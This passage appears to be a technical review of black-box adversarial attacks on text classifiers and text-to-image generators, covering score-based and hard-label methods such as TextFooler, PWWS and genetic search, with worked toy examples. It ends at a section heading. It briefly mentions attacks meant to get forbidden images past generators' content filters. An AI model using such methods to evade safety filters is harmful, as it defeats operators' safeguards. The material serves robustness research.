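# Black-box adversarial attacks on text-to-image systems and text classifiers: score-based and hard-label access

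## What a black-box attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers have built them for image classifiers, text classifiers (which might sort reviews into positive and negative, or news items by subject) and systems that generate images from written descriptions. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, that most early studies gave the attacker full access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model under attack, the *target model*, and read the replies. Each input and its reply make up one *query*, and the *query budget* is the largest number of queries an attack may use to alter one input.

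A text classifier may return a confidence score for every possible label or only the top label, while an image generator returns a picture. An attack that works well with one kind of output may be useless with another, so the first thing to establish about any black-box attack is which kind it was designed for.

### A small classifier to work with

Take a sentiment classifier simple enough to compute by hand. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and a constant (the bias), and turns the sum z into a probability:

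p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights are 1.0 for "warm", 1.5 for "funny" and 0.2 for "film". The words "a" and "and" have weight 0, and the bias is −0.7. For the text "a warm and funny film", the sum is z = 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 2.0, so p(positive) = 0.881. The classifier outputs "positive" when p exceeds 0.5, that is, when z is above 0. The inputs where z = 0 form its *decision boundary*, where the predicted label changes.

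The attacker wants the label "negative" and may make any of three swaps: "warm" for "mild" (weight 0.1), "funny" for "comical" (0.3) and "film" for "picture" (0.1). This gives 2³ = 8 possible texts, including the original. The attacker knows the synonyms but not the weights.

The usual definition of a successful attack on images bounds the size of the change. In the notation of Suya and colleagues, an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, keeps its size ‖δ‖ below some ε, and succeeds if the model's prediction for x + δ differs from the true label of x. The definition assumes, as the survey states, that x + δ has the same true label as x, which is uncontroversial when ε is small enough.

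Text offers no such comfort, because there is no replacing a word by a little. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, therefore put similarity of meaning where the image definition has ε. Their attacker looks for a text x′ that the model labels differently from x and that, among all such texts, has the highest semantic similarity to x:

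maximise S(x, x′) subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x)

Here F(x) is the predicted label and S measures how close two texts are in meaning. The attack also limits the replacements for each word to its 50 nearest synonyms in a set of word vectors, and drops those that are a different part of speech. Even so, a reader might take "a mild film" as fainter praise than "a warm film". If enough readers did, the classifier would be right to change its label, and the altered text would not be an adversarial example. This doubt applies to every success rate for text attacks, which is why the better papers also report quality checks.

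### Access levels as reply functions

A classifier with K classes takes an input x and computes the class probabilities f(x) = (f₁(x), …, f_K(x)). Access levels differ in how much of f(x) the attacker can see.

With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model f, including its parameters, and can compute its gradient, the rate at which each score changes with the input. With *score-based* access, each reply contains the probabilities or some other confidence number, and at most the whole vector f(x). With *hard-label* access, the reply is only the class with the largest probability, argmaxₖ fₖ(x).

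An attacker can also build an attack without the target's replies. A *transfer attack* starts from a *surrogate model* g, which the attacker owns and can inspect. The attacker builds an adversarial example against g and then tries it on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. A *query-free attack* is one built without querying the target model. Many transfer attacks are query-free, but some attackers train or tune the surrogate on labels that they first collect from the target. Suya and colleagues class attacks that mix surrogates and queries as hybrids.

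| Access | What the attacker gets for x | For "a warm and funny film" | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | f, its parameters and gradients | every weight and the bias | gradient-based |
| Score-based | f(x), or part of it | positive 0.881, negative 0.119 | soft-label, score-level, grey-box |
| Hard-label | argmaxₖ fₖ(x) | positive | label-only, decision-based |
| Query-free | no reply | nothing | no interactive access |

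A single word swap shows the difference between the middle two rows. Replacing "warm" with "mild" lowers z to 1.1, which reduces the probability from 0.881 to 0.750. An attacker who sees scores learns that the swap helped and by how much, while one who sees only labels gets "positive" both times and can't tell that the swap had any effect.

### Where the distinction comes from

Two papers on image classifiers, published about four months apart, distinguished these types of access. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted attacks by whether they use gradients, scores, or a surrogate trained on similar data. They proposed a fourth category for attacks that use only the model's final decision, such as the top class or a speech recogniser's transcript. They argued that this category matters in practice because deployed systems rarely expose scores and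 an outsider may not have the data to train a surrogate. They also avoided "oracle attack", then a common name for score-based attacks, because the term doesn't specify what information the attacker receives.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines three settings more restrictive than the then standard one, in which every reply lists the probabilities of all classes. The *query-limited* setting keeps the full list but caps the number of queries. The *partial-information* setting shows scores for only the top k classes. The *label-only* setting shows k labels in order of probability, without scores; with k = 1, this is the decision-based case of Brendel and colleagues. For label-only access, the paper computes a substitute score from how stable the labels are under random noise.

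They tested all three settings against the same ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs), with the same bound on pixel changes. The attack had the hard goal of forcing a particular wrong class. In the query-limited setting, it succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90%, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Removing that one probability from the reply raised the median number of queries by a factor of about 54.

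That factor compares particular algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of losing the score. The label-only figure is also based on 100 images, while the others are based on 1,000. A later comparison by Suya and colleagues had the opposite result. They adapted a strong score-based method to the setting where only the top class's confidence is visible and allowed it up to 100,000 queries per image. An existing hard-label attack, which ignored the confidence, mostly beat it. The extra information makes a better attack possible, but someone still has to find that attack, and only one of the published methods they surveyed had been designed for top-k scores.

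For text classifiers, the partial-information setting is often equivalent to full score access. A sentiment classifier with two classes has probabilities that sum to one, so an attacker who sees the top label and its probability can calculate the other. In such cases, the only distinction left is between score-based and hard-label access.

Later papers use different terms. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, write "score-level" where others write "score-based". Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, class soft-label access as grey-box and reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only predictions. Under that usage, the standard setting of 2018 would not be black-box. "Score-based" and "hard-label" are less ambiguous because each describes what the system returns. Both kinds of attacker are black-box in the ordinary sense that neither sees the parameters.

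### How much a label can tell

Since the label is computed from the scores, an attacker who has scores can always discard them and run a hard-label attack. The general form of this observation is the data processing inequality, which Garcia and colleagues use in their analysis of hard-label attacks. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, counts the bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let X be the hidden weights, Y the scores for a chosen input and Z the label. The label can then never reveal more about the weights than the scores do.

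A reply that can take only K values carries at most log₂ K bits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) applies this limit to a related problem, recovering a language model's internal scores through an interface that returns no probabilities. It divides the total information wanted by the most that one query can yield, which gives the minimum number of queries any attack needs. The best attack in the paper exceeded this minimum by only about one query per score.

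For a sentiment classifier, K is 2, so a label carries at most one bit. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the limit is just under ten bits. If the toy classifier returned its probability to three decimal places, the reply could take 1,001 values, so the limit would also be just under ten bits, even with only two classes.

In practice, a label usually carries much less information than the maximum possible. Almost every small change to the original text leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker can predict most replies and learns little from them. If 95% of replies are "positive", each carries about 0.29 bits on average. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 candidate texts flips the label and the attacker has no idea which. An attacker who can only test one candidate at a time needs about 500 queries on average to find it, because nearly every reply is the expected "no". If each reply carried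 a full bit, about ten queries would be enough. A label comes closest to a full bit near the decision boundary, where either answer is about equally likely, so the boundary is a good place for a hard-label attacker to query.

The bound limits what an attacker can learn about a model. It does not determine how many queries a successful attack needs, because an attacker can fool a classifier once without reconstructing it.

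### When the reply is an image

A text-to-image system outputs an image rather than a label, so an attack on it can't be defined as changing the label. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) define an untargeted attack as a subtle change to a prompt that makes the system generate an image with a different meaning from the one the clean prompt produces.

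In Stable Diffusion, the open-source generator that most of this research uses, a *text encoder* E turns the prompt x into vectors, and a random seed s fixes the starting noise. The generator G removes the noise step by step, guided by the vectors, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The image is therefore G(E(x), s), and a prompt x′ is adversarial if it reads almost like x but G(E(x′), s) no longer shows what x describes. A hosted service may add a *content filter*, a classifier that blocks prompts or images it classifies as breaking the service's rules, so the reply is either an image or a refusal.

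The toy classifier returns the same number whenever it receives the same text, but an image generator can return different pictures for the same prompt if the seed changes. A single bad picture therefore proves little about the prompt. A 512 by 512 colour image at eight bits per channel contains over six million bits of data, but it doesn't include a confidence score, so the attacker has to decide what to measure in the image.

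Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, avoided the image during the attack. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a published model trained to match images with captions, and anyone can run CLIP at home. The attacker in their study appends a string of at most five characters to the prompt, chosen to push the encoder's output as far as possible from where it was:

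minimise cos(E(x), E(x′))

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. The attack is called "query-free" because it doesn't need to run the generator until the altered prompt is ready.

Other papers disagree on how to classify this attack. Zhang and colleagues list it as white-box. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) puts it in a black-box setting but notes that the encoder is still part of the diffusion model. In *CAHS-Attack*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe its greedy and genetic versions as "query-based black-box attacks", which is true only if calls to the attacker's own copy of the encoder count as queries. They also call their own method black-box, though it too reads the target's encoder. The attacker sends the generator no queries but has full access to one of its components. This is more access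 than a hard-label attacker has, and it depends on the target using a public encoder. A comparison of "black-box" attacks on image generators and text classifiers can therefore easily compare an attacker who has part of the model with one who sees only labels.

"Targeted" also varies in meaning. Against a classifier, it means forcing one chosen wrong label. Zhuang and colleagues use it for erasing one chosen object from the picture, and Zhang and colleagues for getting forbidden content past a system's safeguards. Bypassing safeguards is a different aim from testing robustness, which means checking whether the system still draws what the prompt describes. Robustness failures can occur without an attacker. *ProTIP* (2024) counts random perturbations and ordinary human errors as adversarial examples, and estimates how often they cause failures instead of searching for the worst one.

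Other work sounds similar but attacks a different kind of system. *SD-NAE* uses Stable Diffusion to attack an image classifier. It adjusts the vector that represents the class name in the prompt so that Stable Diffusion generates natural-looking pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The error is in the classifier's output, whereas in an attack on a text-to-image system it is in the generated image itself.

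### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* for a classifier is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack changes the label. Inputs that the model already had wrong do not count, since there was nothing to break. *After-attack accuracy* is the model's accuracy on a test set once the attacker has worked on every input. The two are linked. If the attacker leaves the model's existing errors alone, then

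after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

If a model classifies 90% of inputs correctly and an attack succeeds on 80% of those, the model's accuracy falls to 18%. Papers tend to report either the attack success rate or the after-attack accuracy, and a low after-attack accuracy can partly reflect a model that was already inaccurate before the attack.

Neither figure means much without a measure of how much the attack changed the text. The *perturbation rate* is the share of words changed, so replacing one word in "a warm and funny film" gives a rate of 20%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) applies the same measure to prompts. Its tests of misspellings, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings concentrate on rates below 50%, because higher rates rarely occur in practice.

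*Semantic similarity* is the cosine between the embeddings of two texts, where an embedding is a vector that a language model assigns to a whole sentence. It is easy to compute but only approximates equality of meaning. An attacker of a text classifier wants high similarity, as evidence that the meaning survived. In attacks on text-to-image systems, low similarity can be the goal. Zhuang and colleagues minimize the similarity of two prompts, as measured by the target's own encoder, and rely on the five-character limit to keep the prompts alike for a human reader. Xia and colleagues also report low text similarity as a success, so a figure of 0.3 would be a good result in this literature but a poor one in work on text classifiers.

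The usual measure for generated images is the *CLIP score*, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text. Zhuang and colleagues score each image against the original prompt and average over 20 prompts with ten images each, which reduces the effect of the random seed. Clean prompts averaged 0.277, prompts with five random characters added averaged 0.271, and prompts altered by the best version of their attack averaged 0.203. No fixed score marks a wrong picture, and the baseline varies with the prompts. Xia and colleagues measured 0.279 for short clean prompts and 0.318 for long ones. A CLIP score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of the same prompts unattacked. Some papers require more than a drop in the average score. *RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) judges an attack by both how reliably it succeeds and how inconspicuous its prompts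 are.

Queries also take time and often money. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a million-query attack on one commercial image classifier would cost about $2,400. Formento and colleagues report the average number of queries both over all attacks and over successful attacks only. The two averages can differ widely because a failed attack may use its whole query budget before it stops, and an average over successes alone leaves those queries out.

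## Attacks guided by confidence scores

A text of n words with T acceptable synonyms for each word has (T + 1)ⁿ versions, since any word can also stay unchanged. A 20-word text with ten synonyms per word has about 6.7 × 10²⁰ versions. That is too many to test, but an attacker who sees confidence scores doesn't need to test them all, because each score shows whether a change moved the text towards the decision boundary.

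### Ranking words, then replacing them

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which became a standard score-based attack. It ranks the words of a text by their influence on the classifier, then replaces them in that order until the label changes.

To rank the words, TextFooler deletes one at a time and queries the target model with the rest of the text. Write F_Y(X) for the score of the correct label Y on text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the deletion leaves the label unchanged, the importance of w is the fall in the score:

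I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to another class Z, the attack adds the rise in the score of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With only two classes, the bracketed terms are equal, so the score is doubled for a deletion that flips the label. TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

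For each remaining word, starting with the most important, the attack collects up to 50 synonyms with the same part of speech and a word-vector similarity above 0.7. It puts each candidate into the text and uses a sentence encoder to check that the meaning has stayed close enough. Only texts that pass go to the target model. If any of them changes the label, the attack returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers F_Y the most, if any does, and moves on to the next word.

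In the paper's prose description, the similarity check compares each new text with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares each new text with the current, partly altered version. Under the pseudocode, several small shifts in meaning could add up without any of them failing the check.

### A run on the toy classifier

The toy classifier from the previous section gives "a warm and funny film" a score of 0.881 for "positive". An attacker who ignores the stop words "a" and "and" makes these six queries:

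| Query | Text sent | p(positive) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the original | 0.881 | positive |
| 2 | "funny" deleted | 0.622 | positive |
| 3 | "warm" deleted | 0.731 | positive |
| 4 | "film" deleted | 0.858 | positive |
| 5 | "a warm and comical film" | 0.690 | positive |
| 6 | "a mild and comical film" | 0.475 | negative |

Deleting "funny", "warm" and "film" lowers the score by 0.258, 0.150 and 0.023 respectively, so the attack tries to replace them in that order. Replacing "funny" with "comical" lowers the score to 0.690, which is not enough to flip the label. Also replacing "warm" with "mild" lowers it to 0.475 and flips the label, so "film" is unchanged. The published pseudocode would take eight queries, because it also deletes the stop words before it filters them out.

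The first five replies all have the label "positive". Everything the attacker decided before the last query, including which word to replace first and whether to keep "comical", depended on changes in score too small to change the label.

For a text this short, six queries is more than random search would need on average. Only seven altered versions exist and two of them flip the label, so trying them in random order would find one of those two after 2.7 queries on average. Ranking helps more on longer texts, where random trials rarely succeed.

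### What the ranking contributes

Jin and colleagues attacked up to 1,000 test texts per dataset. One target was BERT, a language model they trained further as a classifier. On one-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per text on average. On full-length reviews from IMDB, a film website, the attack reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries per text on average.

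When they then picked words at random, keeping the replacement step and the share of changed words the same, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) later tested random word order without a limit on changes, letting the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. This attack fooled BERT on 90.5% of IMDB reviews and changed 13.3% of the words, while the paper's own ranked attack fooled it on 96.4% and changed 7.5%. A good order therefore matters most when the attacker wants to change few words.

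The quality checks also make the attack harder. Without the sentence-similarity check, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on the short reviews to 6.2% with only 131 queries, but average similarity to the original fell from 0.65 to 0.58. In a sample of 100 short reviews altered with the check in place to fool a different classifier, human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time.

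### Testing synonyms before choosing the order

Deleting a word shows how much it matters to the classifier, but not whether replacing it with a synonym would help the attack. If the classifier gave "comical" the same weight as "funny", TextFooler would still try to replace "funny" first and gain nothing. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, addressed this with PWWS, an attack that tests every synonym before it replaces any word.

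For each word w, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers the correct label's score the most and records the drop, ΔP(w). It also measures the word's saliency S(w), the drop when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. It ranks the words by

H(w) = softmax(S)(w) · ΔP(w), where softmax(S)(w) = e^S(w) / Σᵥ e^S(v)

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to one. PWWS then makes the chosen replacements in order of H until the label changes.

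Every saliency is the original score minus some probability between 0 and 1, so two saliencies in the same text differ by at most 1. One word's softmax weight can therefore be at most e ≈ 2.7 times another's. The drops ΔP can differ by a much larger factor, so they can easily outweigh the saliencies.

In the toy example, the drops are 0.191 for "comical", 0.131 for "mild" and 0.011 for "picture". This gives the same order as TextFooler but takes eight queries instead of six. On a longer text, the additional testing can greatly reduce the number of words replaced. Against a convolutional network trained on IMDB reviews, PWWS reduced accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words. Ranking by saliency alone replaced 14.38% of the words and left accuracy at 9.64%. PWWS was less effective with more than two classes. On news items with four possible topics, it reduced the same type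 of network's accuracy from 90.56% to 56.72%.

### Scores as fitness

TextFooler and PWWS are greedy attacks that never go back to a word they have replaced, so an unhelpful early choice stays in the text. Population-based attacks avoid this by working on many altered texts at once. They need a *fitness function* to rank these texts, and the target model's score for the label the attacker wants serves as one.

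Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm with 60 texts per generation and at most 20 generations. To replace a word, the attack picks one at random and finds up to eight near-synonyms. A language model selects the four that best fit the context, and the attack keeps the one that gives the target label the highest score. Each new generation keeps the fittest text from the last and fills the remaining places with children of paired texts, with fitter texts more likely to be chosen as parents. Each child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, then undergoes one more word replacement.

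Suppose the population for the toy text includes "a mild and funny film" and "a warm and comical film". Their scores for "negative" are 0.250 and 0.310, compared with 0.119 for the original. Both are still labeled "positive", but their fitness makes them likely to be chosen as parents. A child inherits "mild" from the first and "comical" from the second with probability 1/4, and that combination flips the label.

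The genetic attack succeeded 97% of the time against a sentiment classifier on IMDB reviews cut to 100 words, and it changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that repeated the basic operation without a population succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. When 20 volunteers classified the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, replaced the genetic algorithm with particle-swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocking birds. Each of the 60 particles is a version of the text. The algorithm records the best version each particle has reached, ranked by the score for the wanted label, and the best version reached by the whole swarm. In each round, it may copy words from either of these into the particle. Each word position has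 a "velocity" v, and the word there is copied with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). The copying favours the particle's own best text in early rounds and the swarm's best in later ones. The algorithm also replaces words at random to add variety, but these replacements become rarer as the text moves away from the original and stop once half its words have changed.

Zang and colleagues also compared search methods using the same synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database. Against BERT on IMDB, particle-swarm search succeeded on 96.2% of texts, genetic search on 92.9% and the greedy search from PWWS on 73.0%. They did not give the methods equal numbers of queries, so part of the difference in success may come from searching for longer.

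The full attack took replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks each sense of a word into basic units of meaning. HowNet gave about 14 candidates per word on IMDB, compared with three or four from the older methods. The attack succeeded against BERT on 91.2% of short film reviews, but crowd workers gave the original label to only 72.0% of a sample of the successful texts. On those figures, about 66% of attempts fooled the model without changing the label human readers would give. The workers matched the official label on only 90.0% of unaltered reviews, so some of the mismatches on altered reviews are ordinary disagreement.

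### The counterpart for continuous inputs

Words change in jumps, but pixel values can change by tiny amounts, which lets an attacker estimate the gradient from scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on image classifiers around this idea. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. To estimate how a loss f changes with pixel i, the attack raises and lowers that pixel by a small step h and queries the model both times:

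∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a vector with 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. The attacker computes f from the returned probabilities. When any wrong label will do, the loss is

f(x) = max{log F_c(x) − max_{i≠c} log F_i(x), −κ}

where c is the correct class and κ ≥ 0 sets how far past the decision boundary the attack tries to go. The loss is positive while the correct class leads and reaches zero at the boundary. The logarithms keep it informative when one class has nearly all the probability. The attack minimises this loss together with a penalty on the size of the change.

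TextFooler's deletions are a coarse version of the same measurement, with one large change per word instead of two small ones per pixel value. The Inception-v3 classifier takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so one full gradient estimate requires 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates a random batch of 128 values at a time, which takes 256 queries. It also begins with a change on a 32 × 32 grid, enlarged to fit the image, and moves to finer grids when progress slows. On the finer grids, it concentrates on the regions that have changed most so far.

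Such small steps need precise scores. Raising and lowering the toy classifier's sum z by 0.0001 from 2.0 gives probabilities that differ by only 0.00002, so both round to the same score at three decimals. If the classifier returns only a label, the measured difference is zero unless the decision boundary lies between the two points.

### How the number of queries grows

The number of queries a greedy attack needs follows from its steps. Let n be the number of words in the input, T the number of synonyms per word that pass the checks, and k the number of words the attack replaces before the label changes.

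| Search | Queries | With n = 20, T = 10, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every altered version | (T + 1)ⁿ − 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁰ |
| TextFooler | 1 + n + kT | 61 |
| PWWS | n(T + 1) + k | 224 |

The toy runs fit these formulas, with n = 3, T = 1 and k = 2. In the table, doubling the number of synonyms adds 40 queries for TextFooler but 200 for PWWS, which tests synonyms for every word. When Jin and colleagues used TextFooler against BERT, the average number of queries rose roughly in proportion to text length, from 166 for 20-word reviews to 4,403 for news articles averaging 885 words.

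The number of queries the genetic attack makes depends on its population size. A population of sixty texts with four candidate words each requires up to 240 queries per generation, regardless of text length, though longer texts may need more generations.

Maheshwary and colleagues measured the cost of all four attacks against BERT on IMDB and compared each with their own method:

| Existing attack | Its queries | Its success rate | New method's queries | New method's success rate |
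|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 81,350.6 | 99.0% | 737 | 97.4% |
| Genetic | 7,944.8 | 66.3% | 378.6 | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 1,583.9 | 97.5% | 562.9 | 96.4% |
| TextFooler | 1,130.4 | 98.8% | 750 | 98.4% |

Each row uses the synonyms and checks of the existing attack, so results can be compared only within a row. The particle-swarm figure is hard to reconcile with the original description, in which 60 particles and at most 20 rounds imply little more than a thousand queries. The tested version must have used more particles or rounds, or scored many texts that the description leaves out.

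Success rates also vary between papers. PWWS succeeded on 97.5% of reviews here, but its search method succeeded on only 73.0% in tests by Zang and colleagues. Those tests used shorter reviews and rejected any text with more than a quarter of its words changed.

### Spending fewer queries

The new method in the table still ranks words before replacing them, but it gets part of the ranking without querying the target. Maheshwary and colleagues trained a separate model on similar texts, such as restaurant reviews for an attack on a film-review classifier. This model gives each word an attention weight, which measures how much the word contributed to the model's prediction. The method is therefore close to what Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack.

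The rest of the ranking needs queries, but the method avoids testing near-duplicates. It substitutes each of a word's synonyms in turn, embeds the resulting texts as vectors and groups them by *locality-sensitive hashing*. The hash records which side of each of five random planes a vector falls on. Two vectors 18 degrees apart fall on the same side of one plane with probability 0.9 and of all five with probability 0.59, while very different vectors usually land in different groups. The attack queries one text from each group and keeps the largest drop in score. It then ranks words by this drop multiplied by their attention weight.

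Across the datasets and models tested, this method used 62% to 74% fewer queries than PWWS. The paper reports at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler, but its own results range from about 12% fewer on short texts to 39% fewer on IMDB. The advantage was clearest under a fixed limit of 1,000 queries per text, where the method fooled the classifier on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best existing attack.

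In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) objected to fixing the important word positions in advance. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the replies so far and uses it to choose the next query. The model learns a separate relevance for each word position, so the estimate of which words matter can change during the attack. To keep this practical for long inputs, they divided the text into blocks and fitted the model to only a sample of past queries. A final stage searched for an adversarial text with fewer changes. They reported higher success rates than earlier methods, with fewer queries and fewer changes, on both text and protein sequences.

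The older attacks are still the usual reference points. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) lists PWWS, the particle-swarm attack and TextFooler among the representative score-based methods, along with BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to propose replacements that fit the context. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also uses TextFooler and the particle-swarm attack as examples, and the latest score-based attack it cites is from 2024. Both papers propose attacks for hard-label access. *LBA*'s method still estimates each word's importance, but does so by counting how often a change at that position has appeared in texts that flipped the label.

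## Attacks guided only by the predicted label

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank words the way TextFooler or PWWS does. In the toy example, deleting or replacing any single word of "a warm and funny film" leaves the label "positive". In *TextDecepter*, Saxena (2020) describes this as the central difficulty of hard-label access, because the attacker can't tell which replacement to choose unless a single one flips the label of the whole text, and often none does.

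### Flipping the label first

Hard-label attacks usually start from a text that the classifier already misclassifies and work back towards the original. The attacker replaces words at random with synonyms until the label flips, then tries restoring the original words one at a time. The attacker keeps each restoration that leaves the label wrong and undoes any that makes it correct again.

| Query | Text sent | Label | Result |
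|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the original | positive | starting point |
| 2 | "a warm and funny picture" | positive | replace another word |
| 3 | "a mild and funny picture" | positive | replace another word |
| 4 | "a mild and comical picture" | negative | start restoring |
| 5 | "a mild and comical film" | negative | keep "film" |
| 6 | "a warm and comical film" | positive | return to "mild" |
| 7 | "a mild and funny film" | positive | return to "comical" |

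The attacker ends with "a mild and comical film" after seven queries. TextFooler, which used scores, found the same text in six. The number of queries depends on the order in which words are replaced. If "film" had come last, the label would have flipped after two replacements and the attack would have taken five queries.

The attacker learns little from the replies to queries 2 and 3, but the replies to queries 5 to 7 show which replacements the attack needs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built the attack in *TextHacker* on this asymmetry, having observed that replacing a few words in an adversarial text often changes the label back. In the toy run, the fully altered text has z = −0.2, much closer to the decision boundary than the original at 2.0, so the attacker learns more from each reply.

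The final text is only locally minimal. Changing either remaining synonym back to the original word would undo the attack, but on a longer text a different set of synonyms might flip the label with fewer changes. Most work on hard-label attacks tries to find those better texts without using too many queries.

### The optimisation problem

Maheshwary and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on hard-label attacks, look for the misclassified text most similar to the original. To turn this into a single quantity that a search can maximise, they fold the condition on the label into the objective:

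maximise S(x, x′) + δ(x′), where δ(x′) = 0 if F(x′) ≠ F(x), and −∞ otherwise

The attacker can compute the similarity S with a sentence encoder on their own machine, as often as they like. Computing δ requires a query to the target model, and the reply shows only whether the text qualifies as an adversarial example.

Every text that the classifier labels correctly has the value −∞, so the attacker can't use the objective to tell which of these texts is nearest to the boundary. Once the attacker has one misclassified text, they can use the similarity S to rank it against other misclassified texts. S then guides the search as the confidence score does in the attacks of the previous section, but it measures only closeness to the original text and gives no information about the classifier.

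If success only requires changing the predicted label, a hard-label attack succeeds as soon as its random replacements flip the label, and the later steps improve the quality of the text. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares four hard-label attacks that share the same random start, so it reports a single after-attack accuracy for all four, which for BERT was between 0.1% and 2.8% on five datasets. Success rates therefore distinguish these methods only when a paper also limits how much of the text may change.

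### Random start, restoration and genetic search

Maheshwary and colleagues' attack has three steps. The first looks for a misclassified text. It picks 30% of the word positions at random and replaces the words there one by one with random synonyms, querying the target after each replacement. It stops when the label flips or the chosen positions run out. This step would fail on the toy text, because 30% of five words is less than two and no single replacement flips the label.

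The attack then puts each original word back on its own, queries the classifier, and discards any restoration that makes the label correct again. It sorts the remaining restorations by how similar the resulting text is to the original and applies them one after another in that order until the label becomes correct again. For a 200-word review with 60 replaced words, replacing and restoring words takes at most 181 queries: one for the original, 60 to replace words, 60 to test single restorations and 60 to combine them. Because the attack stops restoring at the first failure, some words further down the list may stay replaced unnecessarily.

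A genetic algorithm then makes the text more similar to the original while keeping the label wrong. Its basic operation, *mutation*, works on one replaced position. It first puts the original word back, and keeps it if the label stays wrong. Otherwise, it tries every synonym of the original word. Among those that keep the label wrong, it chooses the one that makes the text most similar to the original, provided the text is at least as similar as it was before the mutation. Mutating the text at each replaced position gives the starting population.

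The search then proceeds much like the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, but it uses similarity to the original text as fitness instead of the target's score, and its population consists of texts that already flip the label. The population holds 30 texts, one pair of parents produces all the children in a generation, and the search runs for at most 100 generations.

The choice of parents only slightly favors texts with higher similarity. The probability of choosing a text is proportional to e raised to its similarity, so a text with similarity 0.9 is only e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.8. Most of the improvement must therefore come from mutation and from saving the best text.

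The paper tests what each step contributes by attacking BERT with and without the last two steps. SNLI, in the last column, is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other.

| Steps after the random start | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | Yelp: words changed | SNLI: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.60 | 24.3% | 34.6% |
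| Restoration only | 6.0% | 0.80 | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Genetic search only | 4.2% | 0.81 | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 0.89 | 6.7% | 16.7% |

For an average IMDB review of 215 words, the number of changed words falls from about 43 to about seven. Restoration alone achieves more than four fifths of that reduction. The genetic search alone achieves slightly more, but without restoration it runs at least five times slower because it has many more replaced positions to work through.

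The starting text also affects how many words the attack ends up changing, because the later steps can't fully repair a bad start. When the attack drew its first replacements from the whole vocabulary instead of from synonyms, it ended up changing 18.0% of the words instead of 10.7% on one-sentence film reviews (the MR dataset), and 15.3% instead of 6.7% on Yelp reviews.

The main weakness is the large number of queries. One mutation may test the original word and up to 50 synonyms, so a generation of about 30 texts can use around 1,500 queries. Later attacks try to produce texts of the same quality with far fewer queries.

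### Learning which words matter

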